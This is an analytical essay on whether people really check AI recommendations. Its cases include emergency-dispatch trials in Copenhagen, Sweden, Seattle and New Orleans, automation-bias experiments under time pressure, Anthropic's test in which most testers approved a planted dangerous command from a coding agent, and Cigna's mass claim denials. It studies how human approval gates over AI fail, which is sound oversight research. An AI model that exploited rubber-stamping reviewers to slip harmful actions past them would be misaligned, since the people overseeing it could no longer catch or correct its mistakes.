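The second chemical plant experiment comes closer, because its students had to choose between following an alarm at once and checking it first. When 90 percent of alarms were true, students most often followed them without checking, even though a check took only eight seconds and was always right. They made the right decision on about 87 percent of the alarms, while students whose alarms were almost always false reached 98 percent because they checked more often.

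This suggests that approval requests may fail for a different reason from alarms. Nurses stop responding to alarms because so many need no action, whereas a dispatcher might stop checking recommendations because nearly all are right. If so, cutting the number of requests may not be enough, and improving the software could make dispatchers more likely to miss each remaining mistake. The total harm could still fall, because the software would make fewer mistakes.

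Probability matching would be hard to spot at an approval gate. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a dispatcher who has noticed this refuses 50 of them more or less at random. She will stop two or three of the wrong ones and turn down 47 or 48 that were right. Her 5 percent refusal rate would match the software's error rate, so a manager who saw only that figure could easily conclude she was checking every request.

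## What happens when an AI advises a 911 or 112 dispatcher?

Few researchers have tested AI alerts on dispatchers at work. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Most tested software on records of past calls, and only two were randomised trials with real dispatchers, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden.

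### The Copenhagen trial

In Denmark, the police answer 112 calls and bring in a medical dispatcher, who in Copenhagen is a nurse or paramedic. From September 2018 to December 2019, software from the Danish company Corti analysed these calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It converted speech to text and, for each second of conversation, recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest from everything said so far. If the probability passed a fixed threshold, the software could display an alert on the dispatcher's main screen.

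In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the alert helped. A random number generator assigned each eligible call that crossed the threshold to one of two groups. In one, the dispatcher saw the alert; in the other, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but didn't display it. A dispatcher who saw no alert therefore couldn't tell whether the call was below the threshold or the trial had hidden the alert. The people who reviewed the recordings and analysed the results didn't know which group a call belonged to.

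A dispatcher could ignore an alert and continue the call. If she accepted it, her instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately, on suspicion alone.

| Stage | Calls |
|---|---|
| Received during the trial | 226,130 |
| Analysed by the software | 169,049 |
| Flagged as a suspected cardiac arrest | 5,847 |
| Assigned to a group | 5,242 |
| Confirmed arrests in the final comparison | 654 |

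The software missed a quarter of the calls because its servers were too small and kept going down. Most of the calls that the researchers excluded after assignment were false alerts. They also excluded repeat calls about the same patient, calls forwarded from other services, requests from the police, cardiac arrests witnessed by an ambulance crew, and cardiac arrests where someone had started CPR before calling.

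With the false alerts removed, the trial could test whether alerts helped dispatchers recognise real arrests, but not whether they would accept an alert when there was no arrest.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
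| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

The small difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). One sentence in the paper swaps the two counts of recognised arrests, but only 296 out of 318 gives 93.1 percent.

The alert did not make dispatchers faster either. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, and when the alert was hidden, 22 seconds after it would have appeared. They seem to have decided at about the same point in the call with or without it.

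The alerts also left dispatchers little time. In Copenhagen they came after 83 seconds on average, and the American Heart Association allows 90 seconds for recognising an arrest. The comparison is rough, because the American figure is a median and the Danish one is a mean that includes about 15 seconds of conversation between the police and the dispatcher. Still, many dispatchers must have had only a few seconds left to notice the alert and judge it.

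### What if dispatchers had obeyed every alert?

Of the 169,049 calls the software analysed, 1,110 were confirmed cardiac arrests. The software flagged 85.0 percent of these, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. But only 17.8 percent of the software's alerts were for confirmed arrests, compared with 55.8 percent of the calls dispatchers took to be arrests.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 that they missed with the alert on the screen and 32 that they missed with it hidden. They would also have acted on 4,283 false alerts across the two groups. They had sent the full cardiac arrest response to 2,764 of these calls anyway, presumably because the patient seemed to have something equally serious. The other 1,519 would have received it because of the alert, raising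 the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent, from 56,449 to 57,968.

1,519 extra responses ÷ 54 extra arrests recognised ≈ 28 responses per arrest

The 54 arrests in this division come only from the 654 in the final comparison, but the false alerts come from every call that the trial assigned to a group. Across all 1,110 arrests, the software flagged about 83 more than the dispatchers recognised. If obeying the software had added at least that many recognised arrests, dispatchers would have sent about 18 extra responses, or fewer, for each one.

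Over the 16-month trial, 1,519 extra responses come to about three a day for a city region of 1.8 million people. Each would also have tied up a doctor's vehicle. There are presumably fewer of these vehicles than ambulances, so their workload would have grown by more than 2.7 percent.

Recognising 54 more arrests would also have saved fewer than 54 lives, because dispatchers started CPR instructions in 69 percent of the arrests they recognised. At that rate, about 37 more callers would have received instructions, and only some of those patients would have survived. If dispatchers had obeyed the alerts, they would also have recognised the arrest 20 seconds sooner in the 296 calls where they both saw the alert and recognised the arrest. If each minute's delay reduces the chance of survival by 7 to 10 percent, those 20 seconds would have improved each patient's chance by 2 or 3 percent.

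A service with ambulances to spare might accept 28 extra responses for one more recognised arrest, especially if it can cancel them on the way, but a service with patients already waiting might not. A current model would probably require fewer extra responses, since speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2018.

### Why did the alerts make so little difference?

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have given the dispatchers more training. The results have other possible explanations.

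One is that dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5 percent of these arrests. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10 percentage points, but even a perfect score with alerts would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect.

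The baseline was high partly because the comparison included only arrests that the software had flagged, and in those calls the caller had probably said something that suggested an arrest. Among the confirmed arrests outside the comparison, dispatchers recognised only about 57 percent. Alerts may also be more useful at other centres. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review in which dispatchers recognised 79 percent of arrests overall and fewer than half at the worst-performing centres.

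Dispatchers may also have distrusted the alerts. More than four in five were false, and the software didn't explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* A dispatcher couldn't see which of the caller's words had triggered the alert, so she had nothing specific to check. Alarm fatigue from the number of alerts is less likely, because the whole centre saw only about five a day. Dispatchers also didn't respond by probability matching, which would have made them miss most of the cardiac arrests instead of 7 percent.

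Some alerts may have come too late, because even with an average lead of 20 seconds, the dispatcher could already have been sure in many calls when the alert appeared. Lee and colleagues describe a Swedish study with a similar lead, in which software detected cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94.

Twenty seconds is also about as long as it takes to ask a frightened caller whether the patient is breathing normally and get an answer. A dispatcher who checks every alert this way will recognise the arrest at about the same time as she would have without the alert. If dispatchers in Copenhagen did this, the unchanged recognition time is as much a sign of careful checking as of disobedience. Researchers could use the recordings to find out which it was by comparing the questions dispatchers asked after visible and hidden alerts.

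Software and dispatchers also tend to fail on the same calls, so an alert may be missing when a dispatcher most needs one. Lee and colleagues cite a later analysis of errors by a cardiac arrest detector in routine use, which found that missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues list much the same obstacles for dispatchers. For example, between 30 and 60 percent of patients in cardiac arrest gasp, and callers and dispatchers often mistake this for breathing.

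Finally, the same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on calls where the trial hid the alerts.

Dispatchers' already high recognition rate is probably the best explanation for the small gain in recognition, and time spent checking the alerts may explain why they did not recognize cardiac arrests faster. Distrust may have contributed, but direct evidence for it is limited to the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how late the alerts appeared in those calls.

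### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

In the other trial, dispatchers had more time but a harder choice. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, worked with dispatch centres in two Swedish regions, where patients who need a non-urgent ambulance sometimes outnumber the ambulances. When an ambulance becomes free, a dispatcher must decide which patient gets it.

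The trial covered 1,245 of these situations between 2021 and 2024. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In about half the situations, chosen at random, the software marked the patient with the highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was low. It calculated the risk from the patient's details, the answers to standard questions and the nurses' notes. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance.

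The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst condition, according to a standard score based on pulse, breathing and other vital signs. Dispatchers were correct 68.3 percent of the time with the software's advice and 62.5 percent without it. Picking patients at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, so the task was difficult even for experienced staff.

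The advice changed what dispatchers did. They chose the patient the software recommended in 80.9 percent of situations where they could see the recommendation, and in 54.0 percent of those where it was hidden. They were also faster with advice, taking a median of 96 seconds from pressing the button to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it.

It is less clear how much the dispatchers used their own judgement. The colours gave them reason to question orange recommendations, which were correct 67.4 percent of the time, more than red ones, which were correct 78.5 percent of the time. Yet they followed the two at almost the same rate, 80.3 percent for orange and 81.7 percent for red.

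Their refusals didn't help on average either. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been correct 72.2 percent of the time instead of 68.3. They may still have shown some judgment in which recommendations they refused, because refusing the same number at random would have brought them down to about 66 percent, assuming two patients in each situation. But the gap between 66 and 68.3 percent amounts to roughly 16 situations, so it could be luck. Some refusals may also have been better than they seem, because a nurse can know of a danger that vital signs don't show.

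The main result is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They warn that just changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can change whether the result is statistically significant. Dispatchers also seem to have repeated some comparisons after the software showed them no recommendation. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and have "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

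With those reservations, the contrast between the trials suggests that people follow advice most readily when they have little other basis for a decision, which is also when they are least able to spot a wrong recommendation. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they needed it, had minutes to act on it, and were little better than chance at making the choice themselves. In Copenhagen, an alert interrupted dispatchers who were talking to a caller and already recognised nine out of ten of these arrests.

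### Seattle's nurse line prompts

Michael Sayre, the medical director of Seattle's fire department, co-authored the Copenhagen trial. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. It first used the company's AI to check whether dispatchers had asked the right questions in completed calls.

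Live prompts began in December 2023. Unlike the Copenhagen alerts, they flag calls that the AI identifies as suitable for a nurse line. The AI analyses every 911 medical call. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the nurse line from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange an online appointment, send the patient to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance.

Approving a wrong recommendation in Seattle can therefore delay an ambulance for somebody who needs one, whereas in Copenhagen it would have sent one to somebody who didn't. When the department began using the nurse line in 2022, it exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from the city's time standards and stopped tracking how long they take. Beekman's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* reports that fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council these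 calls "are now out of our system".

The dispatcher decides whether to transfer each caller, and the department says it doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore the prompts. In a 2024 press release from Corti, Sayre credited the technology with a 50 percent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department corrected this to 32 percent in May 2026. Some dispatchers used the nurse line much more than others, and Sayre had hoped the prompts would also reduce this difference, but he told a symposium in 2025 that they hadn't.

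### Why these facts don't show whether dispatchers exercise judgement

Suppose that dispatchers transferred 1,000 callers to the nurse line in the year before the AI prompts began and 1,320 in the year after, a 32 percent rise. Suppose also that the AI issued 2,000 prompts in the second year, 400 of them wrong, and that every transfer that year followed a prompt. Two very different groups of dispatchers could each produce those 1,320 transfers.

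| | Dispatchers who judge each call | Dispatchers who rubber-stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Right prompts accepted | 1,280 of 1,600 (80%) | 1,056 of 1,600 (66%) |
| Wrong prompts accepted | 40 of 400 (10%) | 264 of 400 (66%) |
| Callers transferred | 1,320 | 1,320 |

These numbers are invented. To tell the two groups apart, the city would need to know how often dispatchers accept correct prompts and how often they accept wrong ones, which requires finding out what happened to the callers. The AI may not have caused all of the 32 percent rise, because the department also faces a growing number of calls and has no comparison group without prompts.

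If every dispatcher accepted every prompt, those with a similar mix of calls should have used the nurse line at similar rates. They didn't, so at least some are probably refusing prompts. But one dispatcher could accept nine prompts in ten and another four in ten without either looking closely at individual calls. Greater consistency wouldn't have proved that they were using judgement either, since dispatchers who accept every prompt would also be consistent.

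Because there is no penalty, dispatchers can refuse prompts without fearing for their jobs, but they may still misjudge which ones to refuse. They also face other pressures. For example, a dispatcher who knows that few ambulances are free has a reason to accept a transfer even if nobody would punish her for refusing it.

Seattle could hide a random share of the software's prompts, as Copenhagen did, to test whether prompts cause dispatchers to transfer people who should have had an ambulance. Clinicians who didn't know which prompts were hidden would later review the calls and the patients' outcomes. They would also have to include the false prompts that the Copenhagen comparison left out.

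### The dispute over the programme

The fire department's main argument is that it has too few crews for the number of calls. "We only have so many units to go out the door," Scoggins told the council. If the prompts help identify callers whom a nurse can treat by phone, an ambulance stays free for somebody in greater danger. The department describes its use of AI on live calls as conservative. Corti says its software supports dispatchers without replacing their clinical judgement, and that the increase in transfers followed the department's protocols. Sayre said in 2025 that the system had been validated and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

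That is a large step given the current evidence. In June 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. Beekman quotes Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who thinks it is unclear whether the programme is good or bad and wants to know much more. Other critics object that the city did not tell callers about the AI or review it under its surveillance ordinance. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the same university, argues that someone wrongly sent out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened.

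Critics also worry about bias. According to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a city technology officer warned the fire department in 2019 that the AI could treat some groups of callers unfairly. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but little seems to have been done about them. FireRescue1 reports that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the city to suspend the AI until it has completed a public evaluation. Accents are a particular problem for human approval because if the software gets a caller's words wrong because of his accent, the dispatcher may be struggling to understand him too, so her check is weakest where the software is most likely to be wrong.

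The AI has been blamed for a death that happened before its live prompts began in December 2023. Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022 and was transferred to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, called 911 back several times, and never received care. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says the AI contributed to at least one wrongful death lawsuit, apparently hers. Her case is evidence about the nurse line and shows what a wrong transfer can lead to, whether a person or an AI suggests it. AMR settled the lawsuit in the summer of 2026.

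The council's public safety committee questioned Scoggins in September 2026. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes councilmember Rob Saka as saying that people must stay involved from end to end, and Scoggins assured the committee that they do. Committee chair Bob Kettle was more interested in what happens after the transfer, and wants the city to track ambulances ordered by the nurses and consider holding them to time standards. AMR would have to agree, because it signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington is evaluating the AI, but did not immediately give details.

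Kettle's proposal is about ambulance delays rather than the prompts, but it would supply part of the missing evidence. If the city knew which transferred callers later needed an ambulance, it could begin to work out which prompts had been wrong.

### New Orleans: screening calls when nobody is free

In New Orleans, an AI answers some 911 calls without a dispatcher's approval. A serious crash can prompt dozens of people to call at once, and a caller with a different emergency may have to wait behind them. The city's 911 agency has used AI to deal with this for about two years, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The AI can answer a call only if every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported.

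The software then checks whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it can give information or an update; otherwise, it passes the call to a person. The agency says it does not use the system for any other type of 911 call and has safeguards so that callers can reach a human when they need one.

This is a form of pre-approval, so no dispatcher has to judge a recommendation while talking to somebody else. In Seattle, a dispatcher is already on the line when the prompt appears, but a caller in New Orleans would otherwise be waiting for someone to answer. The AI can improve on that wait without being as good as a dispatcher, provided it doesn't turn away people who need one.

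The most likely serious mistake is for the software to treat a call with new information as a duplicate. A driver may call about a crash that others have already reported, but add that a car has caught fire or that a child is trapped inside. Someone 100 metres away may have seen a second collision. To find out how often the software makes this mistake, the agency could have dispatchers listen to a sample of the calls the software closed and count those that contained new information.

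## When does approval become a rubber stamp, and does time pressure cause it?

To find out whether its dispatchers really decide, an emergency service has to compare the share of right recommendations they approve with the share of wrong ones they approve. If the two shares are about equal, the approval is a rubber stamp. Seattle can't make this comparison because it doesn't know which of its prompts were wrong. Experimenters know the right answers in advance, so they can make it, and some have also varied how much time people get. In most of the experiments that varied time, people rely on advice somewhat more when they are short of it. But some of the worst reviewing on record was done by people who weren't handling an emergency.

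### The test

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and that three reviewers each approve 950.

| | Perfect reviewer | Fallible reviewer | Random reviewer (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved | 950 of 950 (100%) | 925 of 950 (97%) | 902.5 of 950 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 of 50 (0%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 47.5 of 50 (95%) |
| Gap between the two shares | 100 points | 47 points | 0 points |

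A manager who looks only at the approval rate sees 95 percent in each case. Yet the random reviewer stops only 2.5 of the wrong recommendations on average, as does the dispatcher who matches her refusals to the software's error rate. A low approval rate is no better as evidence. A reviewer who refuses half of all recommendations at random stops 25 wrong ones on average, as many as the fallible reviewer, but also turns down 475 right ones.

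Testing whether a dispatcher catches wrong recommendations requires a fair number of them. If she has faced ten and refused five, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. Better software makes reviewers harder to assess because they see fewer errors. If only 1 percent of recommendations are wrong, a dispatcher has to handle about 1,000 to see ten wrong ones.

A dispatcher may also approve a recommendation because she had already reached the same conclusion on her own, whether it was right or wrong. Experimenters therefore often ask participants for their own answer before showing them the advice, then count how often the answer changes.

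Response times can reveal some rubber-stamping. Most adults read about four words a second, so a 40-word recommendation takes around ten seconds to read, and someone who regularly accepts new ones in two seconds can't be reading them. Slow responses are harder to interpret. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people deliberated longer when more was at stake but tended to defer to wrong advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people took much longer to respond to the most persuasive AI explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate overall.

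A more direct method is to mix recommendations known to be wrong with real ones and count how many people stop them.

### Permission requests from coding agents

One large test with planted errors comes from programming. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the programmer's computer and, in manual mode, asks permission first. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a perfect reviewer might approve just as many.

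Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see how people respond to a bad request. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

The other 86 percent approved it. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers approved harmless commands, but if they did so about as often as ordinary users, their two approval rates differ by only about 11 points.

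Anthropic mentions no deadline in this test, but the testers still got worse with repetition. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fast clickers may account for some of that decline, since they would reach their fiftieth request sooner than careful readers.

There are other reasons for caution. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose. The result also suited Anthropic, which published it while replacing most permission requests with an automated check. But the catch rate is so low that it would still be poor after a generous correction for both.

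Claude Code's users approve nearly every command it proposes, but they reject 39 percent of its plans for whole tasks. The rejections are not evidence that users judge plans well, since nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad, and a user may reject a sound plan because she wants something else.

### Early experiments on automation bias

Psychologists were studying this problem in aviation long before AI agents existed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer (Aviation Today, 2000). The students who had only their instruments did better.

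Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the machine doesn't flag it, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's wrong advice, which includes false approvals.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in 2010. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites their review and a meta-analysis of medical studies, which found that wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26 percent more likely. Researchers have mostly linked automation bias to doing several things at once, but it also appears in people with a single task, perhaps because some advice is hard to verify. A dispatcher who is talking, typing and reading a prompt is exposed to both causes.

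### Experiments that change the time available

A time limit puts pressure on people only if it gives them less time than they need. The review of this research in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes time limits from time pressure. The limits in the experiments below range from 2 to 60 seconds, but the tasks differ so much in length that even the 60-second limit was tight for the people who faced it.

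In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked 316 online volunteers to spend 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien was a logic puzzle, with all the symptoms and rules on the screen. The AI, which only some volunteers had, recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a workable but inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some volunteers saw a 60-second timer for each alien, which turned red at zero but didn't cut them off. Volunteers with the AI but no timer took about 76 seconds per alien.

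When the advice appeared together with the puzzle and the AI's answer was wrong or inferior, volunteers gave the same answer as the AI 41 percent of the time without a timer and 59 percent with one. When volunteers had to answer before seeing the advice, the figure rose less, from 36 to 44 percent. But under the timer, those who answered first needed 55 seconds per alien on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who saw the advice at once.

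This is some of the best evidence that time pressure makes people accept wrong advice. But Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often volunteers followed the best recommendations, so we can't tell whether time pressure made them less selective or simply made them follow all advice more often. Following the AI more was still a reasonable strategy overall. The timer reduced accuracy by about 3 points for volunteers with AI advice and 15 points for those without it.

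An earlier experiment by the same team found no significant increase. Its 159 volunteers worked with and without the timer in alternating five-minute blocks, and once they had worked with the timer, they kept working fast without it. If dispatchers also carry habits from busy hours into quiet ones, a centre that compares the two may find little difference.

#### Which answer comes first

Other researchers have found that time pressure makes people follow advice less. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. They were more likely to follow it when they had longer to make the final decision. Having less time to look at the problem beforehand had different effects on different tasks.

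*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares this result with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants saw the AI's prediction at the start and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. Both results could be explained if hurried people stay close to the first answer they have. Time pressure would then increase false approvals when the AI's answer comes first, but when people form their own answer first, it would leave them less time to reconsider, even when they should change their minds.

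Answering before seeing the AI's verdict doesn't necessarily make people better at judging its advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their own. They followed the AI less than people who saw its verdict from the start, but they also rejected more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

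In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 online volunteers pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photos showed the same person. People usually take 5 or 6 seconds when there is no limit, so only the 2-second limit was severe. After the faces disappeared, the volunteers answered, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and then answered again with no time limit.

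Volunteers changed their answer on 17.7 percent of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8 percent of those they had seen for 10. The advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points after 2 seconds and 12 points after 10. When the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44 percent after 2 seconds, 45 percent after 5 and 31 percent after 10. The larger losses at the shorter limits could reflect time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each volunteer saw only two wrong verdicts per time limit, so the experiment was too small to settle whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept bad advice.

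In the same data, with all the time limits combined, volunteers switched to the system's answer on 16 percent of the pairs it got right and 18 percent of those it got wrong. These figures slightly understate how well the volunteers told right verdicts from wrong ones, because they disagreed with the wrong verdicts more often and so had more chances to switch. Counting only the pairs where they disagreed, the published figures imply that they switched about half the time when the system was right and a little over 40 percent of the time when it was wrong. Their approval was close to a rubber stamp because the faces were gone and they could check the verdict only against memory.

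#### Professionals under a countdown

Lay volunteers have no training in the task and no patient to worry about, so the two experiments with medical staff deserve more weight. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with estimates from a real AI that made some large mistakes. Half of the 20 images in each round had a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test.

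In this study, the countdown didn't make participants more likely to abandon a correct first estimate after wrong AI advice. This happened in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. That rate, about 7 percent, understates the risk from wrong advice, because the AI was right in many of the 280 cases.

Time pressure did make the errors bigger. In these cases, the final estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average with the countdown and by 19 without it. In a statistical model, the AI's number also had more weight when time was short, 0.48 instead of 0.41. This shift is modest. If a pathologist's own estimate was 20 percent and the AI's was 40, those weights imply a final answer of about 30 percent with the countdown and 28 percent without it.

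The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Some people would have crossed the 25 percent line on the second attempt anyway, so part of the measured bias may be ordinary inconsistency.

Mastrianni and colleagues tested conditions closer to emergency work with 35 trauma clinicians, most of them surgeons or emergency physicians. The clinicians listened to roughly 90-second reports on 12 simulated injured children. They had until 30 seconds after each report ended to decide which treatments the child needed, such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery. For half of the children, an AI's recommendations on these two treatments appeared when the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

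In 134 of 408 decisions, the clinicians answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 274, their final answers matched 65 percent of the right recommendations (132 of 203) and 48 percent of the wrong ones (34 of 71), a gap of 17 points by the test. But the clinicians had given most of the matching answers before the advice appeared, and the wrong recommendations all concerned borderline cases, which are harder for anyone.

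Among clinicians who had already chosen the opposite answer, 15 of 66 (23 percent) switched when the advice was right, and 2 of 31 (6 percent) switched when it was wrong. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that experts who have just heard the patient's story can tell good advice from bad, even with seconds left. Because everyone had the same time limit, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with more time.

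| Experiment | People | Time available | Effect of less time on following wrong advice | Effect of less time on following advice generally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Online volunteers | 60-second timer or none | Up from 41 to 59% | Not reported |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Online volunteers | 60-second timer or none | Up from 36 to 44%, possibly by chance | Not reported |
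| Cao and colleagues | Volunteers | Longer or shorter time for the final decision | Not reported separately | Down |
| Hua and colleagues | Online volunteers | 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look | No significant change | Up |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology staff | 10-second countdown or none | No more frequent, but larger errors | Up slightly |

Experience seems to help. In Rosbach and colleagues' model, staff with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). But most of the participants had more than 15 years' experience, so experienced people made many of the errors too. Nobody in the experiments had to calm a caller while reading the advice or work through the last hours of a night shift, as dispatchers routinely do, and both would probably make checking harder.

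#### Better scores with less checking

Several studies report only overall accuracy, which can be misleading. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey had people screen X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Time pressure made their decisions worse, and the automated aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. People using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. In a related experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high time pressure, and people were slightly less accurate with the aid than without it.

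An older experiment seems to contradict this. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* reports that Rice and Keller (2009) found people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better.

A higher score under time pressure can hide the loss of the checking that an approval gate is there to provide. Someone who always obeys a machine that is 95 percent accurate will also be right 95 percent of the time, but the machine could get that result without them. Where people did better than the machine, they must have corrected some of its mistakes, so compliance doesn't explain everything Rice and Keller saw.

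### Too many requests, too little information and the cost of refusing

Time pressure in a dispatch centre rarely occurs without other causes of rubber-stamping. The busiest hours also bring the most requests and the least chance to hear each caller out, and a dispatcher may hesitate to refuse advice if she has to justify the refusal afterwards. Cases where one of these other causes is present without urgency can help separate its effect from that of time pressure.

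The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to pick out claims for its doctors to deny. The claims were for payment, so nobody's life depended on an answer within seconds, and the doctors could deny them without opening the patient's file. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal company records that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 denials took ten seconds.

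300,000 claims × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

All of Cigna's doctors together therefore spent about 100 hours on two months of these denials. At five minutes each, Dopke's 60,000 claims in one month would have taken 5,000 hours, and a month has fewer than 750. A proper review was impossible with that many claims per doctor, but Cigna chose that workload. It could have employed more doctors or sent them fewer claims, and it had built a system that let them deny claims in batches.

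Nobody has published the share of wrong denials that the doctors let through, so the test can't be run in full. ProPublica reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, pointed to a reversal rate of about 80 percent for some of Cigna's refusals to authorise treatment in advance, but that rate may not apply to PXDX denials. The test can still be answered in part, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't respond to anything in it, so she will approve a denial equally often whether or not the medical facts support it.

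Patients have sued, arguing that California's rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna replied that it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. If the system only compares billing codes with a list, a doctor's review may add little, but then her signature also adds little and the patient has no reason to think that a doctor considered his case.

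The Cigna doctors and Anthropic's testers show that people can approve almost anything even when no emergency is hurrying them. The number of requests may not have been the only cause, because both groups could also approve requests quickly and had little personal stake in the answer. Longer deadlines alone may therefore not get dispatchers to go back to judging each request. A dispatcher with two minutes for each request and 200 requests in a shift could still end up reviewing them much as the testers did.

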